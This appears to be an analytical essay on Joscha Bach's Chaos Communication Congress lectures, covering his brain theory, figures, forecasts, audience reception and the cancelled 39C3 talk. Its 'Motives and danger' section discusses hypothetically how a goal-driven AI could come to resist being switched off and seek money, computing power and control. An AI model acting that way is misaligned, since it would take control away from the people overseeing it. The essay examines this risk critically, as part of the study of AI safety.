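### Columns that trade messages

At the 2015 Congress, Bach proposed how the brain might carry out this kind of design. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, contains small circuits called cortical columns. Bach estimated that there are 20 to 100 million columns, with 100 to 400 neurons each. In 2013 he had put the number of neurons per column in the thousands; neuroscientists use the word "column" for structures of both sizes. He argued that neurons differ too much to fit together like Lego bricks, so columns give them a standard interface.

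Columns can then link up for a task and separate afterwards. They request computations from one another, prevent conflicting work and signal whether a result is false, probably true or confirmed. The brain also signals in advance the reward for completing the task. Once the organism reaches its goal, every column that helped receives a reward, and the difference between the expected and actual reward determines what the columns learn.

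The Minecraft agent used the requests and confirmations, but not the bounties. Gallagher discussed the comparison with the cortex in a Harvard master's thesis, *Request Confirmation Networks* (2018). The evidence from brains is mixed. Recordings from monkeys show that some dopamine neurons respond to the difference between expected and received rewards, which fits Bach's learning rule. But he assigned the promise to dopamine and the payment to serotonin, whose role is less clear. Neuroscientists also still disagree about whether cortical columns work as units. Bach thought it would be hard to discover the messages by looking at brains, which also makes his proposal hard to test.

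Bach's most speculative idea was a "hyperparameter", a setting for how readily the brain accepts an unfamiliar idea as possible. At a low setting, people consider only likely explanations. At a higher one, they become creative. If it is too high, they invent theories faster than they can disprove them, which is how Bach described psychosis. He suggested that the brain turns the setting up every night to dream, and that geniuses like Einstein have it finely tuned.

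Bach offered no measurements to support this appealing idea. His example of an insight from a dream was the double helix of DNA, but James Watson and Francis Crick worked that out with X-ray data and physical models. If a single setting controlled all these things, vivid dreams, creativity and a risk of psychosis should rise and fall together in the same person, and researchers could check whether they do.

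### Checking the numbers

In 2015 Bach added to his comparison of the genome with software that the brain needs at least 500 kilobytes of the 775 megabytes. He assumed that 2% of the genome codes for proteins and that 5% of this part is active only in the brain:

775 MB × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.775 MB, or 775 kB

So 500 kB is a cautious rounding but not a strict minimum. Many genes are near-copies of one another, so the same information might fit into less space. But the brain also depends on genes that the rest of the body uses.

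The genome's size limits how much of the brain's wiring the genes can specify. The genome holds about 6.2 billion bits, while a brain has at least 100 trillion connections between neurons, or about 16,000 for every bit. The genes cannot list the connections one by one, so they have to provide general rules and leave the rest to growth and learning. This supports Bach's view of the brain as a learning system. But the genome's size does not limit how much computing a brain does, since a short program can take a very long time to run.

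Some of the other figures are wrong. Bach said that a child can understand *Star Wars* at two and a half, after being awake for about 80 million seconds. But two and a half years is 79 million seconds in total, and small children sleep for about half of that time.

He also told his listeners that only two terabytes of visual data would enter their brains in a lifetime, but at the rate he gave for the optic nerve, which brings the data into the brain, the total would be nearly 2,000 terabytes. That rate was one megabyte per second, and eighty years with the eyes open two thirds of the time come to about 1.7 billion seconds. The two-terabyte figure fits the rate he gave for a later stage, one kilobyte per second, after the brain has already compressed the signal.

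His estimate of human memory changed even more. The cheese calculation used 10^15 bits, but two years later he preferred about 100 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of that. With this estimate, the machine would cover Hamburg to a depth of about three metres instead of four kilometres.

### The forecasts and language models

In 2013 Bach asked whether AI needed one big idea or slow, steady progress. He chose the latter and thought hundreds of doctoral theses still had to be written. After the 2015 lecture, a listener asked how many years it would be before Bach could discuss the talk with a machine. Bach said he did not know. He had once guessed 60 to 80 years, but since coming across the idea of self-organising columns he thought it would be "way less".

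ChatGPT made that kind of conversation possible seven years later, so his revised guess was right, though not for the reason he gave, since large language models have no columns that bid for rewards. Bach had also expected AI to master perception first, then mental simulation, and then to gain attention and motivation, which would let it make sense of the world. Instead, language models gained broad abilities from text, and nobody had to solve each item on his 2013 list separately.

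Some parts on his list have reappeared in AI agents built on these models. The text an agent is working with serves as its situation model, saved notes as its memory of the past, and written reasoning as a mental stage on which it tries out ideas. Developers added these features because they were useful, which is modest evidence that Bach had identified parts that a capable agent needs. His motivational system has no close equivalent. Training shapes how a model tends to behave and users give it tasks, but a chatbot can answer a question without a drive such as thirst.

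Bach has adjusted his position on what a mind needs, though he has kept the motivational theory of emotion. In 2013 he included "some kind of universal motivation" among the requirements. Ten years later, in the programme text published by the Chaos Computer Club, he asked whether general intelligence requires consciousness, embodiment and motivation. *Joscha Bach on Synthetic Intelligence annotated* quotes him telling the podcaster Jim Rutt that a machine may never need consciousness like ours because it could "brute force the same thing".

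Current systems show that a machine can be broadly capable without built-in needs, but it may still need something like them to choose worthwhile projects for itself over many years, which is closer to what Bach wanted. Work on that continues, and *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) cites his 2009 book and the later extension of MicroPsi to conversation.

### Motives and danger

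Bach also relied on the separation of intelligence from motivation when he claimed in 2013 that intelligent machines would not seek power unless their motivational system made them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees that the two are separate, arguing that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But he thinks that most goals would give a capable machine a reason to seek power.

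The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made that argument in 2008, at the same conference where Bach presented "Seven Principles of Synthetic Intelligence" (listed in the MicroPsi Project's *Publications regarding the project*). A machine whose only goal was to make the trains run on time could not do so if someone switched it off, and it could do so better with more money, more computers and control over the road crossings. It would therefore have a reason to protect itself and gain power, even though nobody had given it ambition or a fear of death.

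Bach's own design has the same problem. In his formula, a motive becomes stronger when success is more likely or takes less effort, and power makes success likelier and easier for nearly every need. An agent that learns its goals from whatever satisfies its needs would probably learn to want power too. His list of needs even includes competence, which he explained in the lecture as a wish to become "more powerful in many many dimensions".

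One reasonable reply is that a machine whose goals can be fully satisfied has less to gain from controlling everything. The needs in Bach's design have target levels, so an agent with a full water tank has no reason to drink more. But the tank will empty again, so an agent that plans far ahead would still have reason to secure its supply, and Bach wrote that many needs may never be fully satisfied. That reason is stronger the further ahead the machine plans and the more likely it is to succeed, and both increase with intelligence. Bach was right that intelligence alone does not give a machine goals, but it can make a harmless-looking goal dangerous.

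He also claimed that AI adds no danger beyond that of powerful organisations. He had already given a paper on AI and "organizational intelligence" in 2010. In a later interview, he described Intel as sentient in the sense that it has a model of what it is and what it is doing, although people do most of its thinking.

That last point weakens his argument. An organisation that depends on people needs enough of them to cooperate, and employees can refuse an order, warn the public or resign. If AI does the work instead, the organisation can pursue the same goals without that restraint. This would be a new danger even if the AI always obeyed. The programme texts for Bach's 2023 and 2024 lectures do not discuss the dangers of AI.

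## How the hacker audience responded

In 2013, Joscha Bach tried to recruit his audience, telling them "You should all do AI" and then adding "Maybe." He also tailored his jokes to them. In his version of the Christian world view, God runs the physical world like a computer game and has full administrator rights. The devil has them too, but lacks God's vision, because "he is a hacker". The audience applauded, and Bach corrected himself, saying the devil was only a cracker, the hackers' term for someone who breaks into systems to do harm.

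### Nerds, religion and money

Two years later, Joscha Bach included his listeners in his theory. He said people learn most of what they know from others, because nobody could find out very much alone. When authorities disagree, learners decide whom to believe by reputation, which partly reflects power. Opinions then also signal which group a person belongs to. Disagreeing with the boss rarely helps a person, so evolution should have produced people who adopt the opinions around them without effort.

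According to Bach, nerds have a defect in this system. They ask whether an opinion is true, while other people ask whether it is right by the standards of their society. Nerds used to have fewer friends and children as a result. But holding the accepted opinion does not help anyone work with computers, so when computers arrived, nerds got the well-paid jobs.

Bach was joking when he talked of defects, and when he described nerds who cannot see the paper walls of social convention and end up in someone's living room. But he also made two empirical claims, that most people adjust their opinions to their group and that nerds do so less. His only example was the minimum wage, where opinions follow party lines although, he said, nobody understands the economy.

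The first claim has better evidence. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given an obviously wrong answer. The volunteers went along with the actors about a third of the time.

The second claim is much more doubtful. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues asked Americans to interpret a table of figures. When the figures concerned a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When they concerned a ban on carrying handguns, people with that skill divided more sharply along party lines than others did. Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success, but it gives little reason to think that technical ability protects anyone from group opinion. Programmers can find out that their code is wrong by running it, but they get no such feedback on their views about the minimum wage. Hackers are also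 a group themselves, and when a hall of them applauded the idea that they see more clearly than others, they seemed to be behaving much as Bach described.

Bach later put the difference more gently in *Artificial Consciousness and the Nature of Reality*. He says a nerd thinks people communicate to submit their ideas to peer review, whereas others know that the main purpose is to negotiate alignment. This version describes two habits of conversation without implying that nerds are better at finding the truth.

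Bach also used group opinion to explain religion, which he called a "mind virus". Some beliefs change how the believer judges them. A person who has never believed in hell sees no risk in rejecting a religion that threatens her with it, but once she believes, leaving seems to risk eternal damnation. Bach called such a belief an attractor because it is easy to adopt and hard to give up. He added that religions were the first "software" for governing groups of more than about 150 people, which are too large for members to keep track of one another's reputations. The audience laughed loudly when he compared the family tree of religions with that of programming languages. He then admitted that both trees are actually more complicated.

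The attractor is a good idea, and it applies equally to political movements that punish doubt. The historical claims are less certain. The figure of 150 comes from comparing brain size and group size in primates, and in a 2021 reanalysis, Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues found that one version of the method is consistent with any group size from 4 to 520. Researchers also disagree about whether religions with moralising gods made large societies possible or spread in societies that were already large. If these religions did help strangers to cooperate, "virus" is a misleading word for them, and Bach said there was nothing wrong with having one.

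Bach made one testable prediction, though he gave no figures for it. If his theory was right, he said, nerds should find it much harder than other people to believe in the god of a religious institution. In his ranking, that god required believers to assume the most, followed by a spiritual presence, a source of purpose, and a bare first cause of change. Studies in several countries have found only a weak link between analytical thinking and disbelief, and its strength varies from place to place.

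Bach told his listeners how to check themselves for infection. Warning signs included feeling that life would lose its meaning without the belief and being convinced that everyone who disagrees is stupid, crazy or evil. The audience applauded loudly when he recommended rationalism and the Enlightenment as a vaccine.

Bach based his comparison of money with dopamine on his theory of the cortex, in which columns of neurons work for promised rewards. Only a very small part of the brain is allowed to issue these promises. If other cells could make their own dopamine, Bach said, they would set up a bureaucracy and put their neighbours to work for them. Money has the same role in society, because people work now for a later reward. But people and companies can hoard it, starve everyone else of it and use it to turn part of the public against the science of global warming, which led Bach to conclude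 that "our society is a nervous system that lies to itself".

The political point does not depend on the analogy with dopamine, because historians have documented how fossil-fuel companies paid for doubt about climate science. The analogy is also a poor guide to a remedy. Bach thought that a cure would require central control of rewards, and he mentioned the Allende government's attempt to manage Chile's economy by cybernetics, which ended with the 1973 coup. "Maybe it would have worked, who knows?" he said. But citizens, unlike cells in one body, do not share nearly all their interests, so whoever controlled the rewards could use them against everyone else.

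### Questions from the floor

The audience applauded the 2015 lecture but asked critical questions afterwards. One listener brought up the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who described a stage of moral development at which people reason from universal principles instead of their society's norms. The listener asked whether a mind that examines its own thinking could get beyond those norms. Bach was sceptical. He found it hard to say that one species of chimpanzee was better than another, and thought that ethics is possible only within a framework people have agreed on.

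Another listener found the models convincing but objected that they were "another metaphor" for understanding the brain. They compared Bach's nerd with the philosopher Richard Rorty's "ironist", someone who knows that every vocabulary has its limits, including their own. The listener then asked whether existing fields of research could help people understand AI, instead of people always using AI to explain the mind.

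Bach replied that Rorty and the philosopher Judith Butler belonged to "a completely different belief attractor". He said they treat much of reality as a product of social agreement, whereas he thinks norms are social but most of the patterns people refer to are independent of their minds. He then conceded that everything he had told the audience was "very speculative". He asked them to challenge his ideas rather than believe them, because he was "not giving you any truth".

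Bach's answer was modest but avoided the objection. He had a better reply in his 2013 lecture, where he argued that a theory of mind should be precise enough to run as a program, which can fail in a way that a metaphor cannot. The request and confirmation messages of his Minecraft agent met this standard, but mind viruses and society's dopamine were still only metaphors. He also didn't answer the listener's second question, although two years earlier he had urged hackers to learn from other disciplines.

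Someone on the internet asked how people can escape when their beliefs get stuck, as a hill-climbing planner can. Bach did not think they could escape completely, but he advised them to look for intelligent people with very different beliefs and retrace how those people had arrived at those beliefs.

### Applause, views and blogs

The public record shows that many people liked the lectures, but it contains much less evidence of their influence. The organisers kept inviting Bach back, even after a gap of five years, when the Chaos Computer Club's *Speaker* page lists him among the 37C3 speakers. These invitations are the best evidence of the organisers' interest, but only indirect evidence of the audience's.

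Applause comes directly from the visitors, but it depends heavily on the delivery. In the transcript of the 2015 lecture, it follows jokes, compliments to nerds, and remarks about climate change and the Enlightenment. There is none for 16 minutes in the middle, during the scientific core of the lecture, when Bach explained how much the brain can store, how cortical columns might cooperate and how a mind might keep its theories in check. The silence does not mean that the audience disliked this part, since people seldom clap for technical explanations.

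Bach's lecture at the 2016 Congress, "Machine Dreams", did well online for a talk on a philosophical subject, though viewers were more interested in hacking. Soon after the event, flothesof, in *33C3 talks*, collected the view counts for 144 recordings in the club's video archive. "Machine Dreams" came 17th with 4,201 views. The most popular recording, on hacking game consoles, had 21,020, and a lecture called "The Transhumanist Paradox" had 2,094.

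View counts for later lectures by other speakers varied widely. A 38C3 lecture by Kreil and Flüpke (2024) on the data that Volkswagen collected from its cars had 216,938 views by April 2026. *Arafed futures* (Liu and Kühr, 2024), a lecture on AI and art given on the same day as Bach's, had 1,055 by July 2026. These numbers are not directly comparable with those from 2016, because the later recordings had much longer to attract viewers. A view may also last from two minutes to an hour, and one person may account for several.

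Written reactions are warmer but fewer. The blogger who collected the 2016 figures had missed the Congress and called the recording of "Machine Dreams" superb. Voit wrote in *33c3* that it "makes your head explode if you think carefully about it". Elektor Magazine highly recommended the 2015 lecture to its readers, who are mostly interested in electronics. It also reported that the traits of nerds had become an advantage in natural selection for the first time in history. This overstated Bach's point about well-paid jobs, which are an advantage in natural selection only if they lead to more surviving children. None of the three checked his claims against other research or mentioned taking up AI as a result of the lectures.

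Even if a few people credited Bach with their careers, that would not show how much influence he had, because AI grew enormously between 2013 and 2024 and many programmers would have moved into it anyway. To measure his effect, researchers would have to ask a representative sample of Congress visitors what they worked on before and after the lectures, and compare those who heard Bach with similar visitors who did not. They would also have to ask what the visitors believed, because someone can enjoy a lecture, go to work in AI and still reject computationalism.

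### What other speakers said about AI

Many other lectures on AI at recent Congresses were about how companies and governments use it. At 37C3, where Bach asked whether machines could be conscious, the philosopher Mühlhoff spoke on AI, power and inequality (*Chaos Communication Congress 37c3*). A year later, Mühlhoff (2024) announced two lectures with colleagues in *Chaos Communication Congress 38c3*. One was on a proposal to limit the misuse of AI models by tying each model to a stated purpose, and the other was on whether chatbots belong in schools and deserve public money.

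Some speakers examined the technology itself through experiments on particular systems. In *Self-cannibalizing AI*, Liu and Kühr (2023) repeatedly fed an image generator its own output. The pictures gradually turned into purple patterns or a small set of commonplace subjects, depending on the settings. This finding is narrower than anything in Bach's lectures, but anyone with the same software can check it.

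The political emphasis was strong at 39C3 in 2025. The Chaos Computer Club's *39C3* programme lists Katika Kühnreich's "All Sorted by Machines of Loving Grace?", on AI, cybernetics and fascism, as the first lecture after the opening ceremony. Its title and that of Bach's lecture the year before, "Self Models of Loving Grace", both echo a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan. The programme also lists a lecture by Christiane Mudra that traced the ideologies of Silicon Valley from the Italian futurists to today's "tech feudalists". Katharina Nocun described how authoritarian politicians and their supporters use AI-generated pictures and videos. The recording of her lecture had 13,092 views by June 2026, according to the club's *39C3* (2025) archive data.

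These examples help explain why a speaker who treated AI mainly as philosophy could meet political opposition there, though they are not a survey of the programme. Several speakers already regarded the AI industry's ideas as dangerous in themselves.

### The cancelled lecture

Bach was on the 39C3 programme until his emails with Jeffrey Epstein became public. On 21 November 2025 the Boston Globe reported that Bach had written to Epstein about race and differences between men and women. MIT's review of its dealings with Epstein had already revealed that he gave $300,000 for Bach's research. In a published reply, Bach rejected the accusations of racism and sexism and denied that Epstein had influenced the research.

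Bach's own denial cannot settle whether Epstein influenced him. However, Bach and his colleagues had developed the first version of MicroPsi by 2009, before he worked at MIT, so its basic design did not come from research that Epstein paid for there. This does not show whether the money affected which questions Bach pursued later.

The club does not appear to have explained the cancellation publicly. It may have objected to what Bach wrote, his association with a convicted sex offender, or the effect his presence would have on other visitors. A conference can have good reasons to withdraw an invitation without judging whether the speaker's theory is true.

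### The workshop and its charges

On 28 December 2025, critics held a one-hour workshop at the Congress, "Tech-Transcendentalism as Hypermodern Myth and Neofeudal Ideology". It was hosted by an assembly, one of the groups at the Congress, outside the main lecture programme. Jaeger, who also rejects Bach's theory on philosophical grounds, was to speak for ten minutes, with the rest of the hour set aside for comments from a co-host called ElleJay and a moderated discussion.

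In their text at C3VOC, the organisers describe a "delusional" and "anti-human ideology". They argue that the hope of salvation through superintelligent machines is a modern religious myth. They see a political plan behind it to make a few billionaires richer and let them survive the coming crises at everyone else's expense. They link this plan to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to improve human nature, and to several other movements, including effective altruism and longtermism.

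They write that Bach's 38C3 talk reduced the human mind to software, made a fetish of IQ and "basically, called for the dehumanization of humanity". They also object to an interview in which they say he suggested that people could get along with AGI through love, hope and faith.

The workshop's organisers quote Bach as saying "we anthropomorphize people way too much" as proof of the charge of dehumanisation. They took the quotation from a thread by Aline Blankertz on the social network Mastodon, not from the recording, and they give none of the sentences around it. Bach's abstract for the lecture contains neither the phrase nor any mention of IQ. Even if the wording is exact, it need not express contempt for people. Bach had argued since 2015 that the self is a story the brain tells itself, so he may have meant that people are less unified than they suppose and understand themselves less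 well. Another version of the workshop text, also at C3VOC, has "effective dehumanization" instead of "basically". Both qualifiers suggest that the organisers were interpreting Bach's words rather than reporting an explicit call.

The wider political charge reflects a serious concern. Some very rich people use predictions about superintelligence to justify their power, and people who rank human beings by intelligence have often treated some of them as worth less. Bach's emails on race gave the organisers a concrete reason to raise this. His answer to the question about Kohlberg may also worry them, because he offered no protection for human worth beyond what people agree on.

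But the organisers group together people who want opposite things. They write that "doomers", who expect AI to destroy humanity, welcome human extinction, but most people called doomers are trying to prevent it. The accusation of feudalism is also hard to reconcile with Bach's 2015 lecture, in which he attacked rich individuals and companies for starving the rest of society and showed sympathy for a socialist experiment. He may have changed his mind since, but the organisers would need to show that.

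Computationalism also does not imply the politics. A person can think that minds are software and believe that all of them deserve equal rights, or think that only living bodies have minds and still despise other people. Bach's emails are relevant to whether he deserved a stage at the Congress, but they are not evidence against computationalism. To refute it, a biologist has to find something that minds do and programs cannot.

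Some people who discussed the Congress online also defended Bach. One commenter thought his apology rather weak but saw no real offence, and argued that people should be able to discuss in private what they believe to be scientific evidence, even if stating it publicly would cause harm. This is a reasonable defence of private discussion, but it does not entitle anyone to a place in the programme. Another commenter would have liked to hear Bach debate his critics, which the workshop could not offer because its stated aim was to find strategies for opposing the ideology. Nobody recorded the workshop, so there is no public record of how its audience responded.
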